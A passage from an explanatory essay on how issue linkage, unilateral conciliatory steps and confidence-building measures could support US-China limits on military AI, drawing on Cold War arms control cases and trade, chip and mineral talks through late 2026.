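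If a rule requires a person to approve each attack, an army can change that setting in minutes, so the response window may be close to zero from the beginning, whatever happens to computing power. More frequent inspections would hardly help. The rule can last only if a state can withstand discovering the breach in battle and then reply in kind, as with the earlier bans on using particular weapons.

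The argument also does not fit a ban on letting software decide to launch nuclear weapons. A state that secretly automated the decision would not move further ahead each month, and its rival would not become safer by doing the same. The main danger would be a false alarm, which could come in the first week.

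## Linking military AI to trade, chips and other disputes

If the threat to resume arming is too weak to deter cheating on a military AI limit, a government can make its conduct on another issue depend on what its rival does about military AI. Theorists call this issue linkage. For example, the government might offer lower tariffs in return for a limit, or threaten to stop selling chips if the rival breaks one.

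### Exchanges, threats and continuing relationships

Linking two issues can produce a deal when neither issue would produce one alone. Suppose state A gains 4 points from a limit on offensive cyber agents and state B loses 1, while B gains 3 points from a tariff cut and A loses 1. B would refuse the limit alone and A would refuse the tariff cut alone, but a package of both gives A 3 points and B 2. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) uses the economics of exchange to explain how such packages let states complete more agreements that benefit both.

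Axelrod and Keohane's main example of a successful package was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It combined limits on battleships with Japanese assurances about trade in China and recognition of Japan's claim to territory taken from Germany. But packages take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that Tollison and Willett and the negotiation scholar James Sebenius all stressed this drawback. If the extra bargaining took 2 points from each state's payoff in the example above, B would gain nothing from the package.

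A government can also use its strength on one issue to threaten a rival on another. Tollison and Willett thought most well-known proposals for linkage in the 1970s were of this kind. The Nixon administration, for example, got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied.

Axelrod and Keohane borrowed a distinction from Oye that helps in judging such demands. A "backscratcher" asks for compensation to give up something it would otherwise do in its own interest. A "blackmailer" threatens to do something that would hurt both sides, which makes its threat harder to believe.

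Finally, linkage can tie a one-time temptation to a relationship that both sides want to continue. Oye gave the example of a government that fears a sudden devaluation by another country, which would cause a one-time loss in the value of its currency reserves. It cannot undo the loss, but it can threaten to retaliate in trade, where the two countries deal with each other every year. A secret AI advance that could disable air defences creates a similar temptation, and linkage could work the same way if the victim could still retaliate in trade afterwards.

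### How a trade agreement can support an AI limit

Suppose two states have a limit on military AI with the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a trade agreement with T = 4, R = 3.5, P = 0 and S = −1. Both states have a discount factor of 0.4. If they enforce each agreement separately, the threat of permanent retaliation protects the trade agreement but not the AI limit, which needs a discount factor of at least 0.5.

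Now suppose that cheating on either agreement ends both. A state that decides to cheat will then cheat on both at once, since it will lose both anyway. It gains 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 points in that round. With the payoffs of the two games added together, the condition (T − R) / (T − P) gives 2.5/8, or about 0.31.

| Agreement | δ needed | Total from complying at δ = 0.4 | Total from cheating at δ = 0.4 |
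|---|---|---|---|
| AI limit alone | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Trade agreement alone | 0.125 | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| Both, linked | 0.31 | 10.8 | 9.7 |

Both agreements now hold. The trade agreement was worth far more than was needed to stop either state from cheating on it, and linkage uses that surplus to deter cheating on the AI limit. Without a surplus, linkage adds nothing. For example, two linked copies of the AI limit would still need a δ of 0.5, because the gain from cheating and the later loss would both double.

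Linkage can also give inspectors more time. At δ = 0.9, the AI limit alone deters cheating only if the rival discovers a breach within six rounds. If discovery would also end the trade agreement, the limit can deter cheating even when discovery takes 12 rounds. But linkage does not help a deceived state that could lose a war before it discovers the breach.

*Linkage Politics*, by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, develops the theory of such linked punishments. It also extends the theory to links between foreign and domestic bargains, where a broken promise at home can end cooperation abroad, and a broken promise abroad can end cooperation at home. For instance, a president who wins farmers' support for an AI treaty by promising them exports to China may lose that support if the exports never come.

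### When a quarrel on one issue spreads to another

Linked agreements also fail together. Suppose that in each round, false accusations of cheating have a 5% chance of ending the AI limit and a 1% chance of ending the trade agreement. The trade agreement would last 100 rounds on average by itself, but about 17 if it were linked to the AI limit. The states might accept that risk at δ = 0.4, because the AI limit cannot survive without linkage. At δ = 0.6, each agreement would hold by itself, so linking them would add risk for no benefit.

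The SALT II treaty suffered from being linked to Soviet military actions abroad. In March 1978, when Soviet advisers and Cuban troops were helping Ethiopia fight Somalia, President Carter warned that such actions would make a treaty harder to ratify, but insisted that his government had not linked the two. The Senate could still link them when it voted on ratification. Carter signed the treaty in June 1979, Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and in January 1980 he asked the Senate to delay its vote.

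The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan may not have decided the treaty's fate, because the Senate Armed Services Committee had backed a report against the treaty a few days earlier. Linking the two issues did not end all restraint, since both countries mostly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986 although it was never ratified. Carter also stopped most grain sales to the Soviet Union, but Argentina and others sold it grain instead. American farmers resented the embargo, and Ronald Reagan lifted it in 1981 while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

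China deliberately linked two disputes in July 2024, when its foreign ministry suspended talks with the United States on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round of these talks, in November 2023. China gave up little by suspending them, since Washington had been more eager to discuss China's growing arsenal. That made the threat easy to carry out, but it also makes China's motive hard to establish. China may have wanted to punish the United States for the arms sales, or welcomed a reason to avoid talks it disliked.

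Some nuclear diplomacy continued after the suspension. Four months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They were able to make a short statement at a summit despite a dispute that had stopped regular meetings between officials, but a verified limit on military AI would need those meetings.

### What Washington and Beijing linked in 2026

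American and Chinese officials have discussed AI, chips, tariffs and minerals together throughout the autumn of 2026. The talks build on a 2025 truce. In December 2024, China had banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. The ban was retaliation for American chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). In 2025, China also restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, while tariffs on both sides briefly passed 100%.

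The truce that the two presidents agreed to in South Korea already covered some technology controls. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments to drop controls on rare earths and other critical minerals and to stop retaliating against American chip makers. In return, the United States kept its higher tariffs suspended and delayed a rule extending its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*.

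In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare possible agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals, as *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported. At the summit in Washington that week, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, speed up work on military crisis communications, and cooperate further through a Board of Trade (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also extended the truce, but only briefly, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026), and its main terms now expire on 10 January 2027.

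Negotiating several issues at one summit does not make any of them conditional on the others. For example, on 16 November, three days before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need one, because the department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up in China (*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026)). The rule's wide reach guards against a single outside supplier, which can be enough to defeat an embargo.

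Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which the United States holds off on new technology controls and China keeps exporting minerals. China's foreign ministry said the new US chip rule violated the two sides' consensus, while American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly. Each government could therefore see the other as the first to defect, as in the disputes over détente. Because the bargain is unwritten, they have no text to consult to resolve the disagreement.

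On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the press that China was "compartmentalising" the chip rule, or keeping it separate from the truce, but that Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch". Shortly after the extension, a Chinese airline announced a large Boeing order, which helped meet an earlier Chinese pledge.

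| Possible link | What officials said or did |
|---|---|
| Tariffs and critical minerals | Both governments made this link openly in the 2025 truce |
| Chip controls and critical minerals | China made it in 2024 by banning exports. In November 2026 it complained that the new chip rule broke the consensus, but did not bring back the ban |
| Arms sales to Taiwan and relations with China | Trump called the sales "a very good negotiating chip". Other American officials said that policy had not changed |
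| Limits on military AI and competition over technology | Bessent denied it |

After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, a quarrel over chips should not end the understanding, but neither country would lose any trade by breaking it. Making trade depend on the understanding would be risky because neither side can easily tell whether the other is complying, and false accusations would threaten the trade truce as well.

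The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The presidents left Shenzhen without settling the tariff cuts, which would cover about $30 billion of imports on each side, or deciding what happens when the truce expires. An American investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity could also bring new tariffs around the end of the year, although people familiar with it said total rates would stay within the agreed levels. Because tariff relief, the rare-earth pause and now the gallium suspension all expire on 10 January, a dispute over any one of them could threaten the whole truce.

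### What each side could credibly withhold

China's strongest asset is its minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite. The threat to withhold them is credible because China has done so before, and The Straits Times credits Chinese export controls with helping to make Washington back down in 2025. But each time China restricts exports, buyers have another reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a fight before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

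The United States can withhold computing power from China more effectively than it can withhold the chips it currently offers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The new rule could reduce the rented share if American officials can enforce it, but it still lets Chinese firms rent capacity inside the United States and use overseas capacity for systems that recommend content.

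The most advanced chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. A threat to stop these sales would therefore be weak, though an offer of better chips might still interest Beijing.

Washington could also delay weapons for Taiwan. In September, the Heritage Foundation (2026) reported that a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. China would value a longer delay, but Taiwan would suffer most of the harm. A deal to limit military AI that left Taiwan easier to attack might make war in the region more likely.

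### Can chip controls be both a bargaining asset and a way to keep a lead?

American officials defend chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China in AI. If that is their purpose, Washington may be unwilling to relax them for any concession China would make. Suppose relaxing the controls gives China a benefit of 3 points and the United States a loss of 2, while Chinese restraint on military AI gives the United States a benefit of 4 and China a loss of 2. Both sides would gain from the exchange. But if American leaders value the lost lead at 5 points, they will refuse, and Chinese officials who expect a refusal have no reason to offer restraint.

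Even if Washington were willing, it would have to convince Beijing that restraint would make a difference. In the same example, China gains only if restraint raises its chance of getting the chips by more than about 67 percentage points. Suppose Chinese officials think the chance is 10% without restraint and 60% with it, because a later administration or Congress might tighten the controls anyway. Restraint then raises China's expected benefit by 1.5, which is less than the 2 it loses by holding back. The offer also fails if they think the chances are 40% and 90%, because they expect Trump to relax the controls whatever China does.

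Beijing has reasons for both doubts. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) indicates that Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had clashed over chip policy before the November rule. The Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a spying controversy involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had strengthened calls for tougher controls. Trump then publicly supported Huang's return to the company. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for China because it showed that Trump believed in technology exports. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump as their best hope (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

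Relaxing chip controls could also undo the restraint it was meant to secure, because China could use the chips for military AI and would keep them if it broke the agreement. China faces much less of this problem when it supplies minerals, because American factories need regular deliveries.

Those who favour bargaining can reply that Washington does not have to trade away all its controls. It already treats them as adjustable, since it allows sales of the H200 but not of better chips. It could keep its ban on the best chips to protect its lead, and bargain over older chips or rented computing power. Rented access is well suited to repeated exchange because a data centre's operator can cut off a customer within hours and record how much computing the customer uses. Renting would divide one large exchange into many small ones, as in Oye's oil example. China could still keep any model it had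 trained before losing access.

If Chinese chips improve while Washington waits, American chips will lose value as a bargaining asset, even if the controls have slowed China down. Bessent thought Chinese chip makers were "probably many years behind", which would give Washington time to wait. An official who doubts that estimate has more reason to bargain soon.

Treating some technology controls as negotiable seems more defensible than treating all of them as untouchable, but it depends on Washington deciding in advance which ones it would give up and what it would ask for in return. So far, Washington has used the controls mainly to bargain for minerals and a calmer trade relationship. If it makes a concession to keep gallium flowing, it can no longer offer that concession in exchange for restraint on military AI.

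## Making the first move and keeping restraint going

A government that wants restraint on military AI can hold back first in some small way and invite its rival to do the same, without waiting for a treaty or a package deal. The United States might announce, for example, that for six months from 1 March its armed uncrewed aircraft will stay at least 100 km from the Chinese coast. It could ask China to keep its own aircraft equally far from Japan, and say that American flights will resume in September if China has not responded. China could check the promise by radar, without inspectors, and the United States could resume the flights within a day. The limit applies to where the aircraft fly because outsiders can't see how autonomous the aircraft are.

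### Osgood's programme of small steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood's *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) set out a programme for making the first move, called GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). A state first announces the whole programme. It then announces each conciliatory step in advance, takes it on the promised date, and invites the rival to respond without dictating how. It continues with small steps for a while even if the rival does nothing, but takes larger ones only after a response. Throughout, it keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough other forces to resist an attack. If the rival exploits a step, the state retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position.

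Tit-for-Tat cannot end a race that is already under way, because two states that copy each other's arming will go on arming. Suppose the standard payoffs apply, so that each state gets 1 point a round while both arm, and δ = 0.9. State A holds back for two rounds to see whether B will copy it. If B always arms, A loses 1.9 points. If B follows Tit-for-Tat, A loses 1 point in the first round, but both get 3 points in every later round, so A gains 17 points overall. The attempt is worthwhile if A thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that B will copy it. If A instead lost 13 points in each round it held back alone, because B could use the opening to win a war, the chance would have to be above 83%.

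Small steps limit that loss. Oye's example of selling oil in instalments also divides a large risk, but the buyer and seller have agreed on the whole exchange beforehand, and each can stop as soon as the other fails to deliver. A state following Osgood's strategy has no such agreement and has to accept that some of its steps will go unanswered.

A very small step proves little. Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that a gesture reassures a rival only if a state planning to exploit that rival would lose too much by making it. In the example above, a state that tricked its rival into holding back for one round would gain 4 points in the next round, worth 3.6 now, while a sincere state would gain 18. Either might take a step that meant giving up 1 point, but only the sincere state would give up more than 3.6. Several small steps can add up to that much,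 which is one reason to continue after the first gets no response.

### Kennedy's pause in nuclear testing

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President John F. Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also announced talks in Moscow on a test ban. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban that left out underground tests, which avoided a long dispute over inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

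In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a trial of ideas like Osgood's. He also pointed to smaller exchanges, in which the Soviet Union dropped its objection to UN observers in Yemen and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. In the autumn the two countries agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union.

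Much of this apparent reciprocity could have had other causes. Khrushchev had agreed to receive the Western negotiators shortly before the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Kennedy also gave up little by pausing atmospheric tests, since the United States had finished a large series of them in 1962. The speech probably made an agreement easier to reach, but it is unlikely to be why the two governments wanted one. Both countries went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground.

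The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series of tests that it must have prepared during the pause. The 1963 pause lasted longer, partly because negotiators quickly turned it into a treaty whose violation other states could detect.

### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Gorbachev responded on 5 October with comparable cuts and a one-year pause in nuclear testing. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, made further promises in January 1992. Susan Koch's case study, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives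 of 1991–1992* (2012), describes how a small group of American officials prepared Bush's package in about three weeks. A treaty on the same weapons would have taken years and given opponents in both governments far more time to resist it.

This speed mattered because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads. By May 1992, Russia had brought the tactical weapons back from the other former Soviet republics. Shared fear therefore explains at least part of the Soviet response. Bush also gave up weapons that had lost most of their purpose, since many could reach only countries that were no longer enemies. To that extent, the case was closer to harmony than to cooperation.

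The initiatives did not provide for verification. American officials later accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate, and outsiders have no agreed way to determine whether it did. An announced step can bring restraint quickly, but suspicion may replace the goodwill it created if nobody can check that the step was carried out.

### Measuring reciprocity with event data

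Two successes cannot show how often rivals respond to restraint, especially since historians remember successes better than ignored gestures. Some political scientists have used event data instead. They score each act by one state towards another reported in the news, from very hostile to very friendly, and add up the scores for each month or other period.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to each other's conduct over about four decades of the Cold War. They used six series of scores, one for each country's conduct towards each of the other two, and predicted each series from the earlier values of all six. If adding earlier American conduct predicted later Soviet conduct better than past Soviet conduct alone, they counted this as evidence of a Soviet response.

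Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among the three countries, but also a good deal of inertia, as governments kept doing what they had been doing. Dealings between two of the countries also affected how each treated the third. The researchers concluded that a sustained series of friendly steps was more promising than Tit-for-Tat.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why inertia favours repeated gestures. Suppose each state's friendliness in any month equals 30% of its own friendliness the month before plus 20% of its rival's. If one state makes a single gesture worth 10 points, its rival's friendliness rises by 2 points the next month, but the effect fades to 1.2 points and then 0.6 over the following two months. If the first state instead adds a new 10-point gesture every month, its rival's friendliness settles at about 4.4 points.

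These studies can show that one state's conduct tends to follow another's, but they have trouble showing why. If a crisis elsewhere makes both sides more careful, they may seem to be responding to each other. When diplomats agree in private that each country will take a step, the later step looks like a response to the earlier one. A government may also act because it expects its rival to move, which reverses the apparent order of cause and effect. Newspapers miss secret programmes, so the scores would have missed the Soviet preparations to resume testing in 1961. For military AI, where software can change without public sign, event data would probably record what governments say much better than what they do.

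### From nuclear launch to all military decisions

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France did something close to Osgood's first step. In a working paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Biden and Xi made a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting.

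The Lima commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, while the three allies' promise also covers actions that inform that decision, such as judging whether a warning is real.

The incident channel from the Washington summit of September 2026 also appears in both sides' written texts. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it alongside a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's version, which contains the same dialogue and channel but uses the term "super intelligence" where China's text uses "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in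 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The evidence for the Shenzhen talks in November is weaker. Bessent's claim that the presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions comes from a television interview the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's official account, reports no such agreement. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", which could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Chinese officials may have agreed in private to what Bessent described, but they could easily deny it later.

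Bessent also described the agreement in different ways. In the remarks that AsiaOne quotes, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose by itself to attack a truck would break the first version, but would probably comply with the other two if an officer had ordered the wider operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

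### Have these statements changed what either state does?

The table tests each commitment as cooperation, by what states gave up, whether a rival could recognise a breach, and what response would follow.

| Commitment | Form | What states gave up | Could a rival recognise a breach? | Stated response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French promise, 2022 | Published joint text | Little, since it described existing policy | Hardly ever | None |
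| Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Separate written accounts that agree | Nothing visible | Hardly ever | None |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Separate written texts that agree | Some secrecy, if they use it | Only by learning of an incident in another way | None |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | Unclear while "major" has no definition | Seldom | None |

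The nuclear commitments look more like harmony than cooperation, because no public evidence suggests that Washington or Beijing wanted to let software order a launch. They may still be useful, because an officer who opposes automation can cite the president's public promise, and a future leader who wanted automation would have to break it. In December 2024, Congress strengthened the American promise by passing a defence law that made human action in carrying out presidential nuclear decisions part of US policy.

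The incident channel requires more of both states, as a near-miss in the Middle East shows. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the talks, retells a CNN report of the incident. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know about the matter.

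People were involved in every decision in that episode, so the operation would have complied with all of Bessent's versions even if the boarding had gone ahead. The important factor was that one person had the time and knowledge to doubt the software. If the channel had existed, Washington would have had to choose between warning Beijing and concealing an embarrassing mistake. Once CNN published the story, Beijing could have recognised Washington's silence as a breach, but only if the two sides had agreed that a cancelled operation counted as an incident.

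They have not published any such rule. Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover. By 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to Huxiu, the two sides also had not settled who decides when an incident is serious enough to report.

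The talks still have value despite these gaps. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought that regular contact between officials and armed forces might make stability "more durable and institutionalized". This hope is reasonable, but so far the two governments have arranged ways to talk about military AI without visibly changing how they use it.

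### Practical next steps, and how they could fail

Confidence-building measures are the easiest next step. They reduce misunderstanding by making states' conduct more predictable, usually without limiting the size of their forces. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 required 35 states in Europe and North America to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Because the threshold was a number, every government knew when it had to report. Statements about AI need thresholds that are just as easy to apply.

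American and Chinese officials could begin by classifying specific examples, since a general phrase such as "human control" would probably take years to define. They could consider whether a human controls a drone if an officer approves a list of targets and the drone chooses the order, if the officer approves an area and the drone finds its own targets, or if the officer can only cancel an attack that has already begun. Each side could write down its answers before the two compared them. The exercise would fail if the two governments kept using the same phrase for different rules, or if, as China did in its 2022 paper, they defined forbidden weapons so narrowly that no army would want one.

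They could make the incident channel more useful by agreeing on a short list of events to report. One rule might require a warning within 24 hours whenever an AI error had sent one side's forces towards the other's ships, aircraft or territory. Another might cover an AI agent that had entered the other side's military networks without orders. Officials could place a test call every month so that they would notice an unanswered one before a crisis. If a government learned of an incident from the press, as in the case of the cargo ship, that would be an early sign that the channel was failing.

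A working telephone line may still fail when leaders don't want to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. The channel could also fail if one government publicised every admission it received, because the other would then stop making them. An agreement to keep reports confidential for a fixed period would reduce that risk, though it would also delay outside scrutiny.

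Test standards would let the two sides share methods without sharing weapons. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Military officials could start with a few failures that endanger everyone, such as a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator. There is some precedent for this. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would adopt something similar.

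A rival might use some test methods to build better weapons, so each side would have to choose tests that mainly prevent accidents. Even good tests would change nothing if every system passed, or if commanders deployed systems that had failed. The two governments could make this easier to notice by publishing how many systems they had delayed or changed after testing, without naming the systems. A government could invent the figures, so they would offer modest reassurance at best.

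Regular review dates would give both sides a chance to correct misunderstandings and decide whether to take a larger step. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on preventing incidents at sea required annual reviews, where naval officers discussed particular encounters. By contrast, American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round before Biden left office. A missed date would be a clear sign of trouble, but a meeting where officials only repeated their governments' positions would also be a failure.

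The same reviews could decide how a government responds when its rival does not match a step. If China did not keep its aircraft away from Japan, the United States could resume its own flights near China on the date it had announced. It should keep requiring officers to check AI reports before boarding a ship, since that rule protects American forces whatever China does. A government that decides beforehand which measures depend on its rival's restraint can retaliate without giving up its own safety measures, and its rival has less reason to mistake the response for an escalation.
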